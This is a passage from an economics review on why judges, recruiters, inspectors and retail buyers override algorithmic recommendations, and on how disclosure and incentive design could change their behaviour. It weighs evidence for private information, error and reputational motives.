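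The 80 per cent estimate is uncertain, because the 2.0-point increase it is based on could be due to chance. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Leaving sampling error aside, the lowest possible effect of the recommendation in Albright's formula is above zero as long as judges had been using the levels in more than about 51 per cent of cases.

Albright also looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk without a label, and probably without the legislature telling them. They had already released 66 per cent of these defendants without money bail, but the rate still rose by about 15 percentage points. This makes it less likely that judges were simply drawing new inferences about risk.

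### Blame, effort or duty

These results are good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them, but it is less clear that it did so by protecting them from blame.

Albright gives some anecdotal evidence of blame protection. Judges in New York City told their courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail did not match his risk assessment. Kentucky's judges also had reason to worry about public opinion, since trial judges there win and keep office in nonpartisan elections (American Constitution Society, 2018).

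But the law also made overriding slightly more work. Before June 2011, a judge could set money bail without giving a reason. Afterwards, she had to give one if the defendant was low or moderate risk. Saying "flight risk" takes only a second or two, but a busy judge who makes many of these decisions over the phone may still follow the recommendation when she doesn't feel strongly. McLaughlin and Spiess's fixed penalty for every override discourages overrides in the same way, even when nobody is watching.

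Respect for the legislature could also have changed judges' decisions. A judge who thinks elected lawmakers should decide how much risk the public accepts would follow their recommendation even if nobody could find out. Her goals would have changed, and her deference wouldn't be strategic.

The results for defendants with no risk factors fit the effort and duty explanations a little better than the blame explanation. A judge benefits most from an excuse when she thinks the defendant may well get into trouble. If she puts his risk at 2 per cent, she has little blame to avoid, whereas giving a reason is the same nuisance in every case. Yet the rise for these very safe defendants was about as large, in percentage points, as for everyone else. This isn't decisive, because the size of the rise also depends on how many judges were close to changing their minds about each group.

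Albright's wording on this point has become more cautious. The April 2025 version suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. The current abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include the effort of giving a reason. A court could test between these explanations by requiring equally brief reasons for every bail decision, lenient or harsh. If the recommendation still had its full effect, the effort of explaining an override couldn't be the cause.

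Two other studies that Albright discusses show that recommendations can change officials' decisions, but they don't show the officials' motives either. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that when sentencing guidelines were miscalculated, the wrongly high or low recommendations changed the sentences. This could have happened simply because judges trusted the calculations. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released about half as many detainees after their risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

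### How the effect faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the law's first months, the share of all defendants released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

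The effect on who left jail was smaller. In a report for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac calculate that release of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. Bail decisions can change much more than release rates because many defendants can pay money bail and go home. For them, a lenient decision changes only the terms of release.

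That makes the early rise in leniency weaker evidence that judges felt safer about releasing people. Some of them were waiving money bail that the defendant would have paid anyway. In Albright's model, waiving bail in these cases still exposes a judge to more blame, because the public forgives misconduct by a defendant who had to pay. But a judge who cared mainly about keeping dangerous people in jail could have waived it without worrying much about safety or blame.

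Blame protection doesn't easily explain the decline either. The legislature hadn't withdrawn its recommendation, so judges could still point to it after a bad release. Perhaps they learned that voters didn't accept the excuse. Judges may also have paid more attention to the law when it was new, or giving a reason may have become routine. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, so some of the decline may reflect judges' reactions to a different algorithm. Albright's data end just before the replacement, so they can't show whether it contributed.

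### Judges who overrode a recommendation to detain

Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) asked whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16 per cent of defendants.

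The judges took some account of the algorithm's recommendations. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation changed from release to detention, though the score judges saw also changed there. Judges still released 54 per cent of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, but detained only 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

In Kentucky, judges continued to set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Judges there often overrode in the harsh direction, whereas the city's judges often did so in the lenient one. The most likely reason is that the designers of the two recommendations drew their lines in different places relative to what judges already did. Override rates are therefore weak evidence of what judges fear, and they do not refute the idea that judges are more afraid to override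 a recommendation to play safe than one to take a risk.

To measure how well a judge predicts misconduct, Angelova and colleagues had to separate that skill from her willingness to take risks. Suppose she releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 17 per cent of them miss court or are rearrested. The fair comparison is with the 80 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm scores as safest. If only 14 per cent of that group would miss court or be rearrested, her choices have added three percentage points of misconduct. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match it on this measure, however many she released.

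The algorithm's safest 80 per cent includes people whom the judge detained, and nobody saw what they would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a given shift and period, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released practically everyone below a certain score, the behaviour of those defendants would show how risky the whole group was. No single judge does this for every score, so the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against their misconduct rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

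By this method, 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if judges had released everyone. Among the defendants judges did release, 15.9 per cent missed court or were rearrested, so the judges had, on balance, kept the safer people in jail. Since 17 per cent of defendants were detained, the two figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the detained would have done either. That estimate is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 per cent would move it by about six points.

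Using this method, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is wide. On average, human discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. In a more cautious version of the analysis, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

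### Could reputation explain the bad overrides?

A judge who is afraid of headlines may detain more people. The comparison holds her release rate fixed, so this wouldn't count against her. Fear would make her look unskilled only if it changed whom she detained. For example, she might detain a defendant charged with a notorious crime who is unlikely to offend again, and release a shoplifter who will probably miss his court date.

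Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges were concentrating on the most serious misconduct. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only new violent crimes. But their weights used the lowest available cost within each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault. A judge who was mainly afraid that a single murder would make the front page could still look unskilled on this measure.

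The details of the judges' decisions make that kind of fear a less likely explanation, however. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, and people whom a pretrial officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community. A judge trying to avoid blame would surely have been careful with those defendants, so the pattern looks much more like error.

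Weitzner's model provides a different reputational explanation, in which less skilled people override to look skilled. Consistent with one of its predictions, the weaker judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the better judges and for similar defendants. But judges who were simply bad at using extra information would produce the same pattern. The model also fits bail poorly, because nobody learns whether a detention was right.

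### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not identify which judges were in the top 10 per cent because the estimates for individual judges were too noisy. They instead compared the judges who were at least 90 per cent likely to have done worse than the algorithm with all the others. The second group probably still includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm, so differences between the groups may understate how unusual the best judges were. The differences in skill were fairly stable, since judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second.

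Former law-enforcement officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group of judges, although with so few judges this may not hold elsewhere. No other background distinguished the better judges, including experience, party, gender, race or a law degree.

To find out why the better judges did better, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm already used. If the judges had followed these predictions, the two groups would have done almost equally well. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the weaker judges' were worse. This suggests that both groups acted on private information, but only the better judges improved their decisions with it.

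Weaker and better judges also set different conditions of release. For defendants with the same risk score, the weaker judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail, and they did especially badly when they set it. The algorithm's report didn't cover defendants' finances, so judges had to guess how much bail a defendant could afford. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

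In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much various factors affected their decisions to set money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race, than the other judges did. They may have learned this from experience, or they may have been more willing to give respectable answers, but their reported priorities match what they did in court. The questions were mainly about defendants, so the survey can't show how much either group worried about the press or voters.

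### After a violent arrest

One result in the same study is more suggestive of a concern for reputation. Occasionally a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial on another charge. Over her next four shifts, she released unrelated defendants 5.4 percentage points less often than before, though her release rate was back to normal by the fourth. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, while the better judges hardly reacted.

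Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. The event gave the judge almost no information about the next defendant, and she usually hadn't released the violent offender herself. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain it. If a shocking crime makes the public more critical of lenient judges, releasing a defendant becomes riskier for a judge's career for a while, even if she had nothing to do with the crime.

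The details fit overreaction better than self-protection. Most of the extra detentions involved defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Judges who released these defendants could have pointed to the recommendation if anything went wrong, so we would expect judges seeking protection to have become stricter mainly with defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Release rates also fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, which suggests that judges were applying a stereotype of the violent offender. Nothing in the data shows that judges expected the public to apply the same stereotype, though they may have.

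Press coverage would provide a better test. Some of these crimes must have made the news and others not, though all were equally vivid to the judge who heard the case. If release rates fell only after the publicised crimes, fear of blame would be the more plausible cause.

### Judges facing re-election

Elections change how much judges have to fear from the public, but not the information behind an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

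The study covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017 and the other 38 served as a comparison group. According to the appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the two groups saw very similar defendants, and the algorithm recommended detention in 20 per cent of each group's cases. Over the whole period, both groups released about two-thirds of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, so the judges seeking re-election weren't generally more deferential to it and differed from the others only around the election.

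The link between elections and how often judges followed recommendations is the strongest evidence in the court records that judges respond to observers. A judge who followed recommendations because she thought they were accurate would have no reason to trust them more in October than in January. A mistaken belief about defendants wouldn't normally change with the electoral calendar either.

It is harder to tell whether the judges were responding to public scrutiny or to the risk of losing their jobs, because the two rose and fell together. The deference would be strategic either way, but an institution that wanted to change judges' behaviour would need to know which mattered. Publishing fewer details of individual overrides might help if the cause was scrutiny, while longer terms might do more if judges feared for their jobs.

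The recommendations may also have had little effect. A judge who wants to look tough on crime before an election will detain more high-risk defendants, whether or not an algorithm recommends it. Her decisions will then match more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, even if she never looks at them. To show that she was following the recommendations to protect herself, researchers would need to compare defendants whose risk scores were just above and just below the cutoff for recommending detention. If only those just above it were detained more often before the election, and the gap closed afterwards, the recommendation would probably be responsible.

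Angelova and colleagues conclude from the misconduct rates that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively. They may well be right, but the misconduct rates are weak evidence for that conclusion. The 17 judges handled 9,513 cases in 33 months, or about 865 per quarter, of which about 170 had a recommendation to detain. Suppose that in the quarter before the election, the judges detained ten percentage points more of the defendants recommended for detention, and three in ten of the additional detainees would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested. That would have prevented about five incidents among the quarter's 865 cases. A change that small would be nearly impossible to detect, so we can't tell from the results whether the extra detentions were well chosen.

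### What judges say about risk scores

The judges who told Stevenson and Doleac that a bad release has larger consequences for them were probably telling the truth, because few judges would want to exaggerate how much they think about their own position. Their answers show that they fear a bad release, but they don't show that a recommendation reduces that fear.

Other research suggests that many judges give the scores little attention. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, surveyed judges about risk assessment in sentencing and found that their views were sharply divided and their use of it varied widely. Albright cites ethnographic studies by Christin (2017) and Pruss (2023) that found a gap between how officials expected people to use algorithms and how people actually used them. Pruss's paper, *Ghosting the Machine*, concerns judges' resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending.

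A judge who never reads the risk score can't be following it for protection or overriding it to look independent. Her decisions will still sometimes differ from the recommendation, and each difference will appear in the court's records as an override. Albright estimates that before the law required Kentucky judges to consider the risk level, they made about a fifth of their bail decisions without using it. The administrative data don't show which decisions those were, because nobody recorded what the officer and the judge discussed on the phone.

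## What records from hiring and resource allocation show

Employers and public agencies also keep records of what an algorithm recommended and what their staff did. These records often have the same selective labels problem as court records, but some organisations can avoid it by running experiments. Although a court can't both detain and release the same defendant, a retailer can keep a product in some stores, remove it from others and compare the profits.

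### Recruiters who hired against the test

The recruiters who saw test results as green, yellow or red were filling jobs with high turnover. The median worker stayed 99 days, and one in six left after a month, even though the first several weeks were paid training. Hoffman and colleagues therefore judged a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed.

The 15 firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it, after allowing for lasting differences between locations. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. Among workers who had already left, the gain was about 14 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that Hoffman and colleagues gave in an earlier version of the paper, which counted 131 locations.

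The test was clearly useful, but recruiters often overrode it. To measure how often, the researchers treated everyone a recruiter was considering for jobs at one location in one month as a pool. They counted an exception for every pair in which the recruiter hired the applicant with the worse colour but not the one with the better colour.

Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the recruiter hires three greens and two yellows. She has hired each of the two yellows over the seven greens who missed out, which makes 2 × 7 = 14 exceptions. Hiring all five yellows would have made the maximum of 5 × 10 = 50, so her exception rate is 28 per cent. Dividing by the maximum makes pools comparable, since some allow more exceptions than others and an all-green pool allows none. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools was 22 per cent.

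Simply comparing recruiters with high and low exception rates could still mislead. An unpleasant workplace might both attract poor recruiters and lose workers quickly, which would make exceptions look harmful even if they weren't. The researchers therefore compared recruiters at the same location and adjusted for the number of applicants, the share hired and the mix of colours. They also averaged each recruiter's exception rate over all her pools, so that one month of unusually weak green applicants would have little effect.

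Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, was associated with about 6 per cent less time in the job. Workers would stay about 15 per cent longer at a firm with all its recruiters at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at one with all its recruiters at the 90th. The test increased time in the job by about 25 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at locations with a rate one standard deviation above average.

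Hoffman and colleagues tested several other explanations. Some recruiters may have appeared to make exceptions only because greens had turned down job offers, but the result also held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where all the greens were less likely to have refused. Recruiters might also have been choosing people who would leave early but work faster, but at the six firms with data on hourly output, workers hired by recruiters who made many exceptions were no more productive.

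The researchers also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12 per cent longer. This comparison is slightly biased against the recruiters, because the people they eventually hired were probably the best of those they had passed over.

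### Bias, mistakes or reputation

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. In their model, a recruiter's payoff from hiring someone is

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm and *b* is anything else that attracts the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a misleadingly good interview. If *k* is zero, she makes exceptions only when she has good private information. If all recruiters were like this, those who made more exceptions would be the better-informed ones, and their hires would stay longer. The data show the opposite.

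This model doesn't include reputation, because *b* belongs to the applicant and is unrelated to the test colour. A recruiter who wants to look independent benefits from hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, whoever the yellow applicant is. Like a biased recruiter, she would make more exceptions and end up with worse hires, so the results fit this motive as well as they fit bias.

To tell the two apart, we would need to know what the recruiter's boss could see. If the firms had started reporting exceptions to senior managers at different times in different locations, researchers could have checked whether exception rates changed when the reports began. Recruiters would have known no more about their applicants, so a change would suggest a strategic motive. Promotion records would show whether senior managers rewarded exceptions, for example by promoting recruiters who made many exceptions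 over those who made fewer but whose hires had stayed just as long. The researchers had no systematic data on incentives, though a manager at the company that supplied the test told them that recruiters often had targets or incentives of some kind.

It would also help to know whom the recruiter preferred before she saw the colours. If she first favoured the green applicant and switched to the yellow one after seeing the colours, neither private information nor a bad interview could easily explain it. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, run a field experiment on recruitment in which applicants answer interview questions online and an AI assesses the answers. Employers who recruit this way could record the recruiter's own ranking before showing her the AI's.

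Before choosing a remedy, a firm would want to know why a recruiter makes exceptions to the algorithm's recommendations. A cap on exceptions, which Alexander Frankel later analysed, would restrain both a biased recruiter and one who wants to impress her boss, but hiding the exceptions from her boss would help only in the second case.

### Less credit for a standard method

Hiring managers have some reason to think that a formula makes them look less valuable. The psychologist Paul Meehl suggested in 1986 that this fear, which he called the "threat of technological unemployment", leads professionals to resist standardised methods.

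Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, tested the idea in two studies. In the first, hiring managers got less credit for the results of their decisions when they used structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions, than when they used unstructured ones. They also got less credit when they combined the evidence with a formula than when they formed an overall impression.

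In the second study, managers expected others to see them as having less control over hiring if they used the standardised methods. This made them worry about how valuable they would seem to their employer, which made them less willing to use the methods. According to NeoAcademic's blog post on the research, *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by IO Technology* (2016), the hiring method explained 22 per cent of the variation in how much control managers expected others to think they had. A 2020 follow-up, in which each participant judged more than one method, replicated the earlier findings.

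Unlike the test-score data, these studies connect managers' intentions to what they think others will conclude. However, the managers were saying what they would do, and they may behave differently when they have a vacancy to fill. They were also choosing a method, not deciding whether to override a recommendation. A manager might adopt a test to please her employer and then occasionally override it to keep some of the credit.

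Colleagues who give a manager less credit for a good hire because they think the formula made the decision may also blame her less for a bad one. She would then prefer to rely on her own judgement when she is confident about a candidate, and to have the formula's support when she is worried. It would be useful to repeat the first study with hires that failed.

### Restaurant inspections in Boston

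Boston's restaurant inspectors decide which restaurants to visit. They are supposed to inspect each one at least twice a year but were reaching only 40 per cent of them, so the order of visits mattered. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in February and March 2016 that tried to improve that order.

Inspectors first listed the restaurants they intended to visit, in order. The city then added equal numbers of restaurants from two algorithms. One ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Each inspector received the combined list in random order and was told to work down it. The city said it had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but didn't mention algorithms. Inspectors could presumably still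 tell which restaurants they hadn't chosen.

Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, which were much too long to finish, so most of the skipping was unavoidable. But they visited their own choices more often than the algorithms'. They went to 58 per cent of the restaurants that only inspectors had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27 per cent of those that only the machine-learning model had ranked there and 29 per cent for the simpler algorithm. An inspector who worked down a randomly ordered list would have skipped all three groups equally often.

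The city scores each violation from one point, for something like a building defect, to five points, for a serious hazard such as poor refrigeration. The inspectors' own choices averaged 6.8 points, while restaurants chosen by either algorithm averaged about 12. So an inspector who visited her own choice instead of an algorithm's missed about five points on average, the equivalent of one serious hazard.

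That figure assumes that, among the restaurants the algorithms recommended, those that inspectors didn't visit were as dirty as those they did. If inspectors visited only the ones they also suspected, the true loss was smaller. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had picked the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but inspectors may still have chosen based on things only they knew.

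When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the lists, the most common answer was distance. The records don't support this very well, because an unvisited restaurant chosen by the algorithm was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. Inspectors also didn't clearly favour restaurants that were more overdue for a visit, more popular or more likely to have serious violations.

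Glaeser and colleagues think inspectors were probably following their own rules of thumb about which restaurants are dirty. For example, the restaurants inspectors chose had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those chosen by the two algorithms. Favouritism towards owners is less likely, because the city moved inspectors to a new neighbourhood every two years.

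The inspectors had good reasons to choose accurately. Targeting the right restaurants could help their careers, and missing a dirty one might lead to a complaint and an extra inspection without extra pay. But the trial may also have created a reputational reason to skip the algorithms' choices. Each inspector had just told the Head Inspector which restaurants seemed most urgent, and following a different list might have made the inspector look unsure of her own judgement. The city could have tested this by keeping half of the inspectors' rankings confidential.

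Another department told Glaeser and colleagues that 39 per cent of its 36 inspectors never used its algorithm's recommendations. Inspectors with three to nine years of experience were more likely to use them (12 of 15) than newer ones (4 of 7) or those with more than 12 years (5 of 10). In Avery and Chevalier's model of careers, people start out following others too much and later contradict them too much. The lower use among veterans fits this model, unlike the lower use among newcomers, but the groups are too small for either result to mean much.

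### Stock decisions at car-parts retailers

A US retailer of replacement car parts built a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer wanted to know whether they did this out of pride or because they had information the tool lacked.

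*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial that the researchers ran with the retailer. When a buyer wanted to keep a flagged product, the retailer kept it in most stores but removed it from a randomly chosen 15 per cent, so the researchers could see the results of both choices.

The buyers' overrides reduced profits by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised them by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because the great majority of parts were established or in decline.

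The buyers' success with new products is good evidence that they had private information. A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from. While cars are still under warranty, their owners get parts through dealerships, which buy them from the original manufacturers. These manufacturers know early which parts are selling, and buyers told the researchers that they talked to their suppliers about this all the time.

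For older products, pride could still explain the overrides, but so could a mistaken belief that knowledge of the trade is equally useful for every part. Buyers may also have been protecting themselves from blame. A driver whose car has broken down won't wait for a part, so a missing part means an immediate lost sale and perhaps a complaint from the store, while an unsold part only ties up money. If a buyer's boss hears more about lost sales than about unsold stock, keeping the product is safer for her, and fear of blame leads her to override the tool rather than follow it. The retailer could test this by charging unsold stock to some buyers' budgets and seeing whether they reject fewer recommendations.

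*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later trial at a spare-parts chain, where buyers could change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. With these overrides, profits were on average 4.92 per cent higher than when the algorithm used its original forecasts.

The online appendix by Kesavan and colleagues explains why even a well-informed buyer can make a forecast worse. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the buyer's adjustment. Her forecast then has an error of ε + η, with variance

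var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Each adjustment adds its own variance, var(η), so it reduces the variance of the errors only if it tends to offset the algorithm's error strongly enough, with cov(ε, η) < −½var(η). In this trial, the buyers' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. If they had offset the algorithm's errors only half as strongly, they would have made the forecasts less accurate, even though the buyers knew something useful. A record of bad overrides therefore doesn't prove that the decision-maker had no private information.

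The 24 buyers adjusted forecasts very often, but the fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97 per cent of the total gain in profit. Among established products, buyers changed the forecast for 82 per cent of those with high margins and 79 per cent of those with low margins, but only the changes to high-margin products raised profits. Buyers also made larger changes to those products, presumably because they took more care when more money was at stake.

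Buyers changed thousands of low-margin forecasts for no clear benefit. They may have wanted to look busy or been acting out of habit. An employer could test which explanation is right by hiding the number of changes from some buyers' managers.

Results were better in the trial where people adjusted an algorithm's inputs than in the one where they vetoed its recommendations, but part of the difference in profits could come from the choice of products. The earlier veto trial covered only products that the tool recommended removing and a buyer wanted to keep, while the later trial covered forecasts for a much wider range of decisions.

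### Tax audits in Senegal

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose which firms to audit. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that followed, in which an algorithm chose about half the audits in the participating tax offices. The algorithm gave firms a high score if, for example, they reported fewer sales than customs records implied, or much lower profits than similar firms.

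Inspectors were supposed to carry out both kinds of audit in a random order. They had no formal power to reject the algorithm's choices, but they could leave an audit undone, which had the same effect as an override. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had chosen it. The algorithm's audits also detected 47 per cent less evasion, were less cost-effective and didn't reduce corruption.

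World Bank staff have reproduced these results from the original data and code (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*). An earlier version by Bachas and colleagues put the gap in detected evasion at 89 per cent, so its size seems to depend a lot on how the researchers measure it.

The inspectors probably knew more than the algorithm. Bachas and colleagues attribute the results to inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Only about 28 per cent of taxpayers appeared in records from customs or other outside sources. For the rest, the algorithm had to rely on what the firms had declared.

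But the amount of evasion an audit detects also depends on how hard the inspector looks. The lists marked the algorithm's cases as "New methods", so inspectors knew which ones they hadn't chosen. An inspector who expected to find nothing in those cases might have searched less carefully and found nothing as a result. Inspectors may also have had a strategic reason to search less carefully, because their superiors would be more likely to let them keep choosing their own cases if the algorithm's cases turned up little evasion.

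To separate the algorithm's quality from inspectors' effort, the researchers also chose some firms at random for desk-based audits and labeled them "New methods", like the algorithm's cases. Inspectors couldn't tell the two groups apart, so they should have treated both alike. If the algorithm's cases turned up much more evasion than the random ones, the algorithm was better than chance at selecting evaders, and inspectors' effort could partly explain the gap between its cases and those they chose themselves.

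The Director General signed a guideline telling inspectors to follow the order of the lists, and managers pressed them to put equal effort into both kinds of case. An inspector who mainly feared criticism would have complied. However, the experiment didn't change anyone's pay or promotion prospects, and the law barred changes to financial incentives, so ignoring the guideline may have had few consequences.

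Workload may explain some of the reluctance. For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors a spreadsheet of the firm's data or a list of its main warning signs. In preliminary results from 2022, this help made inspectors more likely to start an audit but didn't lead them to detect more evasion. An inspector who was avoiding a case to protect her reputation would have had little reason to start it just because the paperwork was easier.

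In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) find that algorithms did better than officials' discretion in Senegal's property tax because officials had limited knowledge, not because they colluded with taxpayers. Taxpayers who faced the same bill didn't mind whether an algorithm had made the decision, so officials had little reason to override the algorithm for fear of angering them.

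### Which records point to a strategic motive

The table compares the five sets of records. None of the studies varied what observers could see, so the last column gives the best-fitting explanation, which no experiment has confirmed.

| Decision | How often people departed from the recommendation | Result | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (Hoffman and colleagues) | 22% of possible exceptions | Recruiters with more exceptions made worse hires | Bias or mistakes, but reputation fits too |
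| Restaurant inspections (Glaeser and colleagues) | Visited under 30% of the algorithms' choices and 58% of their own | About five violation points missed per visit | Mistaken rules of thumb |
| Removing car parts (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Over half of recommendations | Profit down 5.77%, but up over 23% on new products | Private information about new products; unclear for the rest |
| Sales forecasts (Kesavan and colleagues) | About 80% of established products | Profit up 4.92% | Private information, mainly used on high-margin products |
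| Tax audits (Bachas and colleagues) | Algorithm's audits 17 points less likely to happen | Algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion | Private information, perhaps with less effort on the algorithm's cases |

The only direct evidence of a strategic motive in these settings comes from Nolan and colleagues, who asked hiring managers what they would do. The strongest evidence about the quality of overrides comes from a car-parts retailer that ignored its buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores, but it can't show why the buyers overrode the tool. Researchers could use election timing as a rough measure of when judges had most to fear from the public, but the hiring and allocation records contain no comparable measure.

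Good results don't rule out a strategic motive either. A buyer might keep a new part on the shelves because a supplier told her it will sell, and also to show her boss that her contacts give her information the tool lacks. If her boss hadn't been watching, she might not have called the supplier.

A retailer that already ignores some overrides at random could test, at little extra cost, whether concern for reputation affects buyers' decisions. It would tell a random half of its buyers that their managers will see how often they reject the tool's advice, and the other half that managers will see only total profits. If the first group kept more or fewer old products on the shelves than the second, at least some of those decisions would be meant to impress managers.

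## How incentives, discretion and disclosure could be designed

An organisation can change what observers see, how far people may depart from a recommendation, what they gain or lose from the result, and which cases they decide. Economists have modelled each remedy, but often for human advisers rather than people working with an algorithm. Most of the remedies address either showing off or fear of blame, and can make the other worse.

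### Hiding the algorithm's output

Weitzner considers letting only the worker see the algorithm's forecast. The manager couldn't compare her forecast with the algorithm's, so he could judge her only by whether hers came true. A low-skill worker would then do best by copying the algorithm and a high-skill worker by trusting her own signal, which is what the firm wants.

In the earlier example, the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time, high-skill workers 90 per cent and low-skill workers 55 per cent. Hiding the algorithm's forecast from the manager would raise the accuracy of the workers' forecasts from 79 to 85 per cent, but it would also give him less evidence for deciding whom to promote. When he can see the algorithm's forecast, a worker who overrides it and is right has a 78 per cent chance of being high-skill, and one who follows it and is wrong has a 12 per cent chance. When he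 can't see it, the chance is 53 per cent for any worker who was right and 33 per cent for any who was wrong.

Weitzner also doubts that a firm could keep the algorithm's output hidden. The people who build the algorithm need to see its forecasts to improve it, and they are usually not the people who use it. A firm could perhaps give the builders the forecasts without the workers' names. Stopping the manager from looking afterwards to find out who is skilled is harder, and workers who expect the manager to look will go back to overriding. Hiding the output can work if workers believe it will stay hidden. Almog's freelancers followed the AI more often, and were more accurate, when they thought the evaluator would see only their accuracy.

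The firm could instead hide the algorithm's output from the worker until she has made her own forecast. She would then report her own signal honestly, but her forecast would be right only 72.5 per cent of the time on average, because low-skill workers would no longer have the algorithm's help. The manager wouldn't know whose forecast to trust, so he would have to choose either the worker or the algorithm and rely on that choice every time. Although this is a poor way to produce forecasts, it helps the firm find skilled workers, since a single correct forecast raises the chance that a worker is high-skill from 50 to 62 per cent and a wrong one lowers it to 18 per cent.

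### Showing results but not actions

Before Weitzner, Prat (2005) explained in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* why an employer might get better decisions by seeing less of what an expert does. Prat distinguishes information about the consequences of the expert's action, which helps the employer, from information about the action itself, which can do harm.

Prat's abstract numerical example can be retold as a medical story. Suppose half of all patients have a disease and half of all doctors are good. Good doctors always recognise the disease when it is there but can only guess when it isn't. Bad doctors guess every time, and no doctor knows which kind she is. If the hospital sees only whether each diagnosis was right, a doctor protects her reputation by being right as often as possible, so she reports what she thinks and is right in five cases out of eight.

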